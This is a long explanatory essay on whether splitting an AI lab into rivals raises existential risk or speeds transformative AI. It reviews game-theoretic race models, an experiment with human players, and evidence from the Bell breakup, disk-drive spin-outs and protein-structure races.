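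The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onwards. They chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, with 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10% and 56% in each of the other two. People chose Unsafe more often than not even in the group with a maximum of 90%, where a player who always chose Unsafe and won would lose everything nine times out of ten.

The data did not support the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a 90% maximum were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, a search for patterns after the data are in, so a new experiment needs to confirm them.

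The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. But in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the figure for players who had just chosen Safe was only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

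The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without a control for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payment without risk. A lab losing a real race would still be exposed to a disaster that hit everyone.

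The experiment's main limitation for the question of splits is that every player had exactly one rival. It shows how people behave in a race, but not how much more carefully they would have behaved alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of competitors, using language models as players in races of two to five. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so this is weak evidence about how people or companies would behave.

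### Changing the assumptions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society* with the caveat "should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis". Some of the results are sensitive to small changes.

In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modelled the case where the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk, as it would if both labs ended up with dangerous systems. In the version without information or luck, with μ = 1 and both teams contributing equally, the risk from a bitter split rises from 50% to 75%, and the risk from a mild split (e = 0.5) rises from zero to 25%. Each team now bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful.

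*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning. In the model, a less valuable victory has the same effect as lower enmity. The paper also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

How the teams value the outcomes matters even more. In the original model, a team with the highest enmity considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. But the founders of a break-off lab might resent their old employer and still much prefer its success to human extinction. If a team values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0 and a disaster at −1, repeating the derivation doubles the equilibrium safety level, so the risk from a bitter split into two falls from 50% to zero.

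Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model of two states around a similar idea. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would be less bad, they tend to race, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases the leader pauses while the laggard races, which could also happen between a cautious parent lab and an ambitious break-off lab. These choices depend on how bad the competitors believe a catastrophe would be, so a lab that underestimated the danger would race regardless.

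Real labs can also revise their safety policies, while the teams in the original model choose once. Repeated choices let one side reward the other's restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated that when the maximum risk was 90%, the best of four simple strategies was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment but still keep racing if the danger is low enough. Gan notes that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh with the same set-up, hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back.

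Another assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Participants in the online discussion objected that accidents and security failures damage a company's reputation, and that carmakers fit airbags partly because buyers want them. Suppose customers and recruits reward a careful lab enough to make up for half the speed it loses. A team then gains only half as much by cutting corners, and the equilibrium safety level doubles. With μ = 1, even a bitter split into two would add no risk. Evidence from outside the model is needed to tell whether AI labs receive rewards that large.

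Finally, some team always wins in the model, but nothing determines how long that takes, so the model can't show that a split brings transformative AI sooner. If we treat the winning score as a measure of speed, a split does speed things up. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average winning score rises by about 0.67 when one team becomes two. Skipped precautions account for 0.5 of that. The remaining 0.17 comes from taking the better of two capabilities, each drawn at random from the full range, which assumes that the split creates a second lab without taking anything from the first.

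## What do the newer economic models add?

Economists who have taken up the subject since 2025 add a budget and a timeline to the basic race model, so their models can show what a lab gives up by hurrying and how much sooner it reaches transformative AI.

### Dividing a fixed pool

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so the industry reaches AGI sooner and that AGI is more likely to cause a disaster.

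An invented example shows why. Suppose n equal labs each put a share x of their resources into speed. A lab's chance of winning is its share divided by the sum of all the labs' shares, and the winner's AGI causes a disaster with probability x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. If there is a disaster, every lab loses 1, whoever caused it. Adding a little speed raises a lab's chance of winning at its rivals' expense but makes its own AGI more dangerous. The two effects balance at x = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

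| Labs | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected payoff per lab |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

Carelessness can spoil a win that a lab would otherwise have had. A lab with four rivals has less to lose this way than a lab with one, because it wins only a fifth of the time rather than half. A single lab would put nothing into speed, because the example rewards speed only for beating a rival.

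The last column illustrates what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size, the number of firms above which they race even though they expect to lose by it. With fewer firms, they can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In the example the threshold is three labs. With four, each expects to lose 0.09, but a lab that dropped out while the others carried on would expect to lose 0.27, because it would face the same danger with no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She and her co-authors think it helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while building it.

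The threshold depends heavily on how much each lab would lose in a disaster. If that loss were only a tenth of the prize's value, the threshold in the example would be 12 labs instead of three.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the critical market size. When there are few firms, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the risk, whereas in a crowded market the risk rises. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

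Economies of scale could weaken the result about speed. If three labs waste part of the pool by repeating each other's training runs, they may progress no faster than two, even though they devote more of it to speed. In the example, going from two labs to three raises the share spent on speed from 20% to 25%, so duplication would have to waste a fifth of the pool to cancel the acceleration. The waste would delay AGI without making it safer, because the labs would still neglect safety to beat each other.

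One of the three economists had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025) modelled players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the group less reckless. Both models imply that giving a lone lab its first rival is dangerous, but their results differ on splitting a lab that already has several rivals.

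A cautious lab can reduce the risk of disaster if its rivals believe it will stay cautious. If one of the two labs in the example binds itself to spending 10% on speed instead of 20%, the other has less need to hurry to win, and its best reply is to spend about 15%. The risk of disaster falls from 20% to 13%, and both labs can expect to do better. The promise has to be binding because the cautious lab would otherwise be tempted to go back up to 18% once its rival had slowed down.

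Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help for similar reasons, in some environments. But a break-off lab adds a competitor rather than making an existing one more careful. If a third lab that always spends 10% on speed joins the two ordinary labs in the example, they raise their own share to 22% and the risk stays at about 20%. An ordinary third lab would raise the risk to 25%, so the cautious lab's restraint only about offsets the harm of adding a competitor.

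### Labs that bring their own compute

Gan, whose arrival-time formula gave the dates in the earlier break-up example, makes the opposite assumption about resources, that each additional lab comes with a full supply of compute. The lab keeps 5% for safety research, chooses how much of the rest to use for capabilities research, and leaves what remains for customers. As before, the model covers only the takeoff period.

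A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of its rivals multiplies its odds of winning the prize by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being first.

A lab in this model slows down as long as another month of delay removes enough danger. Gan calls the amount removed the value of a month, V, and measures it in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe might occur. V is high for a lab that is rushing and falls as it slows. The lab stops slowing when V reaches a minimum that Gan calls the hurdle. For N identical labs, the hurdle comes from weighing up what one of them gains and loses by arriving a month sooner:

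1. Arriving a month sooner adds V/N to the industry's hazard, because Gan assumes that each lab is responsible for one Nth of the total. This is the lab's cost.
2. Receiving its profits a month earlier is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
3. The lab's chance of winning the prize, which was 1/N, also improves. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to receive, the improvement is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of what all the labs together stand to receive, Π/(Π + NB).
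4. The lab is content with its speed when cost equals gain, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If all the labs moved together under a common speed limit, they would lose V and gain r by arriving a month sooner. One of them would win the prize either way, so the prize would give them no reason to hurry, and their hurdle would be just r.

Racing labs are therefore faster than coordinated ones for two reasons. The first term of the hurdle is Nr instead of r because each lab ignores the losses that its added hazard imposes on the other N − 1 labs. The second term reflects the contest between labs, in which a lab gains by taking the prize from a rival but the industry as a whole gains nothing.

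With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The hurdle is then 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest, 0.5 from hazard borne by others and 0.25 from the lab's own impatience. A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as a coordinated industry would require.

When N is 1, the second term vanishes and the first is r, so a lone lab has the same hurdle as a coordinated industry. Splitting it means moving down this table:

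| Labs | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capabilities research | Months to the end of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

In the model, the first split does by far the most harm. It brings the end of takeoff forward by 41 months and raises existential risk by 47 percentage points. Going from three labs to four brings the end of takeoff forward by a little over three months and raises the risk by six points. A fifth lab changes nothing, because four already spend as much on research as the model allows.

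The first row is also the hardest to believe. It describes a company that could finish in a year and a half but almost stops its research and takes nearly six years. The company has no foreign competitor and cares little about delay, with a discount rate of about 3% a year. Gan also leaves out the money the company would earn from customers before it finishes. A real undivided lab whose investors wanted better models would go faster, so the table probably overstates the difference between one lab and two.

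### How much of this is assumption?

The row for three labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capabilities research, then chose κ so that three labs spend exactly half. The prize's share and the discount rate are assumptions too. The model adds only the difference between the three-lab row and the others.

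The fitted κ means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time. Three labs would take 29.4 months and run a 49% risk if the market rewarded a lead half as strongly, or take 14.6 months and run an 81% risk if it rewarded a lead twice as strongly. A split would therefore be much less harmful if customers switched easily to whichever model is best.

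Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which is closer to published forecasts. In this version, racing labs accept a month of delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the reduction a coordinated industry requires. A common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 3.8%, a fall of 21 points, compared with 69 points in the baseline. Splits still do harm, but they can add less risk than in the baseline.

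The contest also matters less at 25%. Removing it from the model while labs still ignore the hazard they impose on others closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination in the baseline and 69% in the milder case. If labs are first made to count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap in the baseline and 20% in the milder case. The order matters because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed.

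Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5% to 10%. If the estimate is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs spend exactly half their compute on research, because impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are enough to make them spend more.

Gan's baseline also assumes that the total hazard is the average across labs, so four labs moving at a given speed are together no more dangerous than three. This assumption fits a danger that depends on how advanced the technology is, wherever it exists. If each lab can have its own accident or lose control of its own model, each should add a fixed amount to the total hazard.

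With hazard fixed per lab, a lone lab would take about 55 months and run a risk of about 4%. The hurdle peaks at 8.3% with three labs and falls to 8.0% with four, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs stand to receive. A fourth lab would therefore slow the others slightly, but it would add its own hazard, and total risk in Gan's calculations rises with every lab from one to five. Splitting one of three labs could therefore raise the risk without bringing transformative AI sooner.

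### From a divided pool to two full budgets

A real split initially resembles the first model, then grows closer to the second. When a team leaves, the two organisations share a fixed pool of experienced people, and if an authority breaks up a lab, they also share its fixed stock of chips. Both then raise money. Once each has a compute budget of many billions of dollars a year, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, Gan's assumption that every lab has a full supply fits better.

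In Gan's model, giving each half less compute does not make the early phase safer, as long as the labs have chips to spare. The hurdle determines how fast a lab wants to advance, and that speed depends on the total compute doing research. Two labs with half the usual compute each would therefore put 22% of it into research instead of 11%, and would still finish in 27.7 months with a 53% risk. The earlier calculation, in which halving a lab's chips delayed it by about four months, held the research share fixed.

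This works only because labs in Gan's model earn nothing from serving customers, so they lose no revenue when they move chips from customers to research. A young lab that depends on its revenue is less able to do that. It might instead take the resources from safety, as in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which would put safety work at greater risk in the early phase. New funding eases the pressure to cut safety if there are only a few labs.

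The same reasoning implies that giving every lab more compute would not by itself speed up the labs in Gan's model, unless they were already at the 95% limit. In the other model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has risen along with the pace of their AI models. This pattern fits the second model better than Gan's, though rising revenue and better algorithms could also produce it.

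### If the break-off lab is the cautious one

Founders who leave a lab over safety may intend to go slower than their old employer. Gan tests an extreme version of this by making one of three labs adopt the coordinated pace, which means almost no capabilities research. The other two cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to the coordinated pace would lower the risk to 6%, so the single lab achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

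Most of that improvement comes from the cautious lab no longer being dangerous itself. If the other two had not reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the reduction that a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 10% of compute, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

A fair test of a split also needs a comparison with a world in which the cautious lab never existed. In Gan's table, the risk is 53% with two ordinary labs and 57% with a cautious third. But that difference arises because the hazard is averaged over more labs, so each racing lab treats itself as responsible for less of it. When the hazard per lab is held fixed, the risks are nearly equal, at roughly 56% and 57%, and the first lab finishes after about 20 months in both cases.

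In Gan's model, a very cautious break-off lab does almost no harm, but it doesn't make the world safer than it would have been without the split. Because the lab advances so little, the other labs behave much as they would if it didn't exist. It makes the world safer only if it replaces a less careful competitor.

How rivals respond to a little restraint by one lab depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's business. They speed up if it is small but slow down if it is large, because their better chance of winning it gives them more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so slight restraint doesn't change the rivals' pace. Bueno de Mesquita is more hopeful because competitors in the Chicago model respond to credible caution by slowing down.

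Caution could also mean doing more safety research at the same pace. When Gan raises the safety share from 5% to 25% at all three labs, the risk falls from 75% to 54%, even though the labs respond by raising capabilities research to 75% of their compute. Gan does not report the effect of one lab making this change alone.

Publishing everything would slow the labs far more. In the model, if every lab released its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard its research added, so they would all move at the coordinated pace. This complicates the idea, raised in tchauvin's list, that a split might reduce risk by ending open publication, because secrecy also lets a lab gain the lead that makes racing worthwhile. Gan points out that real publication comes with delays and reaches foreign rivals, so the full effect is unlikely.

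### When can two rivals stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask when two competitors could stop without an enforcer.

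In one model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Advancing it creates a danger that disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at or before the point where the risk of going further outweighs the profit, even for a firm whose rival has already stopped. Each firm knows that if it stops at that point, the other will follow.

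Competing firms stop at a higher level of hazard than a firm without an advancing rival would. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm without such a rival would stop when the hazard reached about 0.43 per unit of time. Two rivals continue until it reaches 0.8, because each step forward also takes customers from the other. In this example, a split nearly doubles the hazard at which development stops, but it doesn't cause an endless race.

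The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Even when detection is fairly quick, each firm prefers to stop second, so both exceed the ceiling for a while.

Racing is more likely when each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's main illustration, with an average detection delay of two units of time, both firms always race to disaster if they put the chance of a reasonable rival below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 17%, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the illustration makes disaster almost certain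 if the race continues, so stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will reciprocate.

Faster detection does not always help. It reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by continuing until the other firm has stopped. At some levels of trust, speeding up detection breaks an agreement to stop together well before detection is fast enough to make either firm willing to stop first.

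Former colleagues know each other's work well, which may give them an advantage in detection. But they may trust each other less if the founders left because they thought the parent lab was reckless. Under this model, the reason for a split could matter as much as the number of labs that result.

Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can change speed at any time. In the model, danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, which advances steadily. If the danger is low, the firms race. If the danger is high, both firms racing all the time cannot be an equilibrium. In one possible equilibrium, the leader slows to the pace of safety knowledge, the follower catches up, and then they advance together.

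Between these cases, either outcome can happen. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3448 per unit of current profit if it also races and 0.3396 if it slows down. Slowing down would bring a period of safety and reduce the firm's value by only 1.5%, but the firm still races because its rival would not slow down in return. A parent lab and a break-off lab could be in this position and race simply because each expects the other to.

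Hidden models cause harm in this middle range because a lab that develops one internally for months can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If the lab had not split, both groups would have known about the model all along.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the loss from a catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. The models differ on whether one lab's restraint can reduce the danger. If a rival will do the dangerous thing anyway, a lab cannot reduce the risk by holding back, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one lab's restraint can lead the other to hold back as well, so a worse danger gives both a stronger reason for restraint.

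### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

Labs also compete over when to release a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can either release now or test for a period first. A firm that releases early keeps more than half of the market later, for example because its users supply data that improve the model. The paper compares the firms' choices with the choice that would maximise their joint profit, which is roughly what an undivided lab would do.

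Competition can cause premature release, and the danger is greater when the two firms' technologies are alike. Suppose that a safe model earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its developer 4.5 before it is withdrawn, and each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Releasing without testing then loses 0.1 on average in the first period, so if testing is perfectly reliable, an undivided lab would wait. But suppose an early release secures 65% of the later market instead of 50%. The extra 15% matters only if both models turn out to be safe:

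- If the risks are unrelated, both models are safe 64% of the time. The head start is worth 0.15 × 0.64 = 0.096, which is less than 0.1, so the firms wait.
- If the models share the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time. The head start is worth 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, so each firm has a reason to release early.

This matters for splits because the founders of a break-off lab know the parent's methods and are likely to build something similar. The two labs' models may well fail in the same ways, at least for the first generation or two. An unrelated newcomer with a different approach would put less pressure on the parent to release early.

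Similarity can also delay release. When two models share the same flaws and testing is poor, each firm can learn whether its own model is safe from what happens when the other releases. Each would then rather let its rival go first, and neither may release even when doing so would be best for both. Choi and colleagues find that premature release tends to occur when the chance of an unsafe model is fairly low, and excessive waiting when it is higher. When it is higher still, no firm releases early, with or without competition.

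In this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, and its rival can learn from the accident. These assumptions fit harms such as fraud or a failed medical system, but an existential catastrophe would leave no second period. The advantages of waiting for a rival to experiment therefore do not apply to the worst risks.

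## What happened when other companies and sciences gained rivals?

Race models depend on assumptions about how much care developers give up for speed, but researchers have measured the effects of competition in other fields. An antitrust settlement broke up the American telephone monopoly, dozens of engineers left hardware companies to compete with them, and biologists often race to publish the same result. These cases show how competition affected the amount and quality of research, although none of these rivalries threatened everyone's survival.

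### The break-up of the Bell System

In the 1970s the Bell System ran more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States and had similar shares of long-distance calls and telephone equipment. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor and the solar cell. Competitors complained that Bell refused to connect their equipment and long-distance lines to its local networks. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, and in January 1982 Bell's holding company, AT&T, agreed to give up the local networks, which became seven independent companies in 1984. AT&T kept the laboratories, the equipment factories and the long-distance business.

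*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) uses patents to estimate how the breakup affected innovation. It compares 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had been active before the lawsuit with 6,144 related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets followed the same trend until 1982 and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Other telecommunications companies also raised their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so they were not just patenting work they would have done anyway.

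Companies outside Bell produced the whole increase. Bell's successors filed about 107 (24%) fewer patents a year than a "synthetic Bell", a weighted average of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's record before the break-up. But by a similar comparison, they filed about 16 (37%) more patents a year that ranked among the most cited 10% in their field.

Long-term research at Bell Labs seems to have survived up to 1990, though many people had feared for it. Work done there between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the highest honour in computing. Basic research made up about 10% of the labs' budget, according to a 1989 magazine article quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer. Ian Ross, the labs' president, said ideas were becoming products about 30% faster.

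Eight years is a short time in basic research, though, and the monopoly had hired many of the prize-winners' colleagues and paid for their laboratories. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs in 1996, and a later owner, Alcatel-Lucent, ended basic physics research there in 2008. The telecommunications industry crashed between those dates, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the break-up.

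The 19% is a poor guide to what would happen if an AI lab were split. The settlement separated Bell's local networks from the businesses that used them, which let in companies that Bell had shut out. The number of American firms making telephone apparatus rose from 259 to 403 in five years. About half of the extra patents came from firms that already had patents in the same narrow field and now had customers to sell to. Breaking up OpenAI would not open a market in the same way, because Anthropic and Google can already sell to its customers.

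Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar rise, of 15%, in oil-related patents after the government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, but Standard Oil too had used its control of transport to exclude competitors. A closer parallel is the German chemical company IG Farben, which the Allies divided into competing companies after the Second World War. Poege (2021) found that patenting rose strongly in the technologies where the break-up reduced concentration, and that German firms unrelated to IG Farben drove the increase.

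### Why a company without rivals may hold back

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces the monopolist's existing sales. Suppose the old product is worth 100 to the monopolist, and a better one would be worth 130 but cost 50 to develop. The monopolist would gain only 30, less than the development cost, so it wouldn't develop the product. A newcomer who could take the whole market would gain 130, so it would. Economists call this the replacement effect.

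Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected people to make fewer calls if someone might record them. Watzinger and Schnitzer think the rise in Bell's most cited patents after AT&T's break-up fits Arrow's account.

Because of the replacement effect, a split can speed up development more when the parent lab has a profitable product to protect. OpenAI had little revenue when Anthropic's founders left, so the effect can explain little of any acceleration that split caused. It might matter more if a successful lab split today.

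Competition can also discourage research, because a company that expects rivals to take its profits has less reason to invest. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues modelled both effects together in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In a simplified version with invented numbers, two firms share a market. If one firm is ahead, it earns 10 and its rival earns nothing. If they are level, each earns 4 when competition is mild and 1 when it is fierce.

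| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| What a level firm gains by pulling ahead | 6 | 9 |
| What a firm that is behind gains by drawing level | 4 | 1 |

Fiercer competition makes firms that are level with their rivals try harder to get ahead, but makes firms that are behind less eager to catch up. When competition is mild, many industries have level firms, so a little more competition raises innovation. As competition grows, more industries have one leader and a discouraged follower, so innovation falls. Plotted against competition, innovation therefore forms an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, measuring competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

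The finding has not held up well. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalysed the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a specialised patent court. Competition and innovation rose together before the break and had no relationship after it. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers. Nobody can therefore use the curve to predict whether one more AI lab would speed the industry up or slow it down. A split also directly changes the number of firms, which is not the same as thinning their profit margins.

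The theory is still useful for comparing splits. Cutting a lab into equal halves creates two evenly matched competitors, each with a strong reason to pull ahead. A small breakaway lab that starts well behind has less to gain from catching up if that would only start a price war. It might do better to look for a different market, as many neolabs have.

### Engineers who left to compete

Studies of spin-outs (or spin-offs), firms started by former employees of a competitor, are closer to Anthropic's case. The best data are on hard disk drives. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) followed the industry from 1977 to 1997. Of 153 new entrants, 40 were spin-outs, whose founders had worked for an existing drive maker within the previous year. The founders typically left in groups of two or three senior people, mostly from research or production.

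These spin-outs did better than other newcomers. Agarwal and colleagues scored each company's technology from 0 to 1 by comparing the data density of its drives with that of the best drive of the same size. The average score was 0.44, and spin-outs scored 0.14 higher than start-ups with no ties to the industry, after allowing for age, sales and other differences. They were also more likely to survive from one year to the next. Only four of the 40 spin-outs began with weaker technology than their parents, and stronger parents tended to produce stronger spin-outs.

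Spin-offs could overtake the companies their founders had left. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) reports that the disk-drive maker Shugart had seven descendants, including the four largest American suppliers of drives to computer makers in 1991. At least 29 semiconductor firms that entered the industry between 1955 and 1976 had a founder from Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum, many of the "Fairchildren" failed and their employees moved to other firms. *Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc* (Klepper, 2007) argues that only the spin-offs among Detroit's car makers succeeded.

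It is harder to establish whether all this sped the industries up, because we can't observe how the disk drive industry would have developed without its 40 spin-outs. But drives shrank in five steps from the original 14-inch design, and Agarwal and colleagues report that spin-outs introduced all but one of the new sizes, even though an established company had already developed the technology. For example, Seagate and Miniscribe had developed a 3.5-inch drive but decided not to sell it, so disappointed employees left and founded Conner Peripherals. The spin-outs brought the new drives to market sooner but didn't cause them to be invented sooner.

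More generally, disk drive companies that were good at inventing or at opening up new markets, but not at both, were especially likely to lose people to spin-outs. An AI lab that keeps a powerful model to itself might lose impatient researchers for the same reason. The disk drive data don't cover founders who leave because they think their lab is moving too fast.

There is less evidence on whether the parent companies slowed down. The usual view is that a parent suffers because it loses key staff and has to rebuild its routines. *A Good Riddance?*, a study of disk drive makers, argues that people overstate this damage because departures can help a company stuck in old habits adapt. Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory, by contrast, never became a major producer after eight of its staff left and founded Fairchild in 1957. But the lab was already in trouble, which was partly why they left.

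One departure may also lead to others. *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* attributes much of the job-hopping among Silicon Valley's inventors to spin-offs, even before the industry had clustered there. Inventors who change jobs take some know-how with them, so a split could keep spreading a lab's methods for years after the founders leave.

In Franco and Filson's model, companies don't do less research when employees can leave with the results. Researchers accept lower pay from a company with better technology in return for the chance to learn from it, which compensates the company in advance. Easier copying then makes society better off, but the model counts only the benefits to producers and their customers, not harm to anyone else. Its favourable result for spin-outs therefore doesn't extend to a technology that could kill bystanders.

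### Races to solve protein structures

To find out how haste affects quality, researchers need to measure quality separately from success, which is difficult with disk drives or AI models but possible in structural biology. To work out a protein's three-dimensional structure, a team grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays through it and builds a model that fits the data. Teams deposit their models in a public archive, which records how long each team took after collecting its data and how good its model is.

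Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared important proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unimportant ones (the 10th). Important proteins were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

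Important proteins might be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide range of proteins and publish only about a fifth of their structures. These groups are a reasonable control because they care less about being first. They spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' work also fell as importance rose, but less than other scientists' did. Subtracting the groups' pattern from that of other scientists gives an estimate of the effect of competition alone.

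Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that a rival team was probably working on the same thing, and others that a rival was unlikely. The table gives all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Important and unimportant proteins | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
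| The same, minus the pattern in structural genomics groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Imagined project with and without a likely rival | 11 months instead of 17 | Score for planned checks 3.4% lower |

In the experiment, the biologists expected to take about a third less time but planned almost as many checks, so they apparently expected to save most of the time in other ways. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks. The archive data, which record what scientists did, suggest that competition did more harm. More than 8,000 researchers in structural biology and other fields answered the same questions, and those in every field expected to take less time when a rival was likely.

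Biologists rushed even though winning these races brought only a modest advantage. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the business school magazine at Hill's university, projects that come second are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. An AI lab that expected the winner to take most of the market would have a stronger reason to rush.

Other teams later solved many of the same structures again, which closed about 75% of the quality gap. But a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. The average wait for an improved version was 3.1 years, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Letting the first team take its time would have cost less. AI labs can also correct many faults after releasing a model, but they could not redo the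 tests after a catastrophe.

### Does rivalry favour engineering over discovery?

These studies give more support to tchauvin's hunch that rivalry speeds up engineering than to the idea that it slows discovery.

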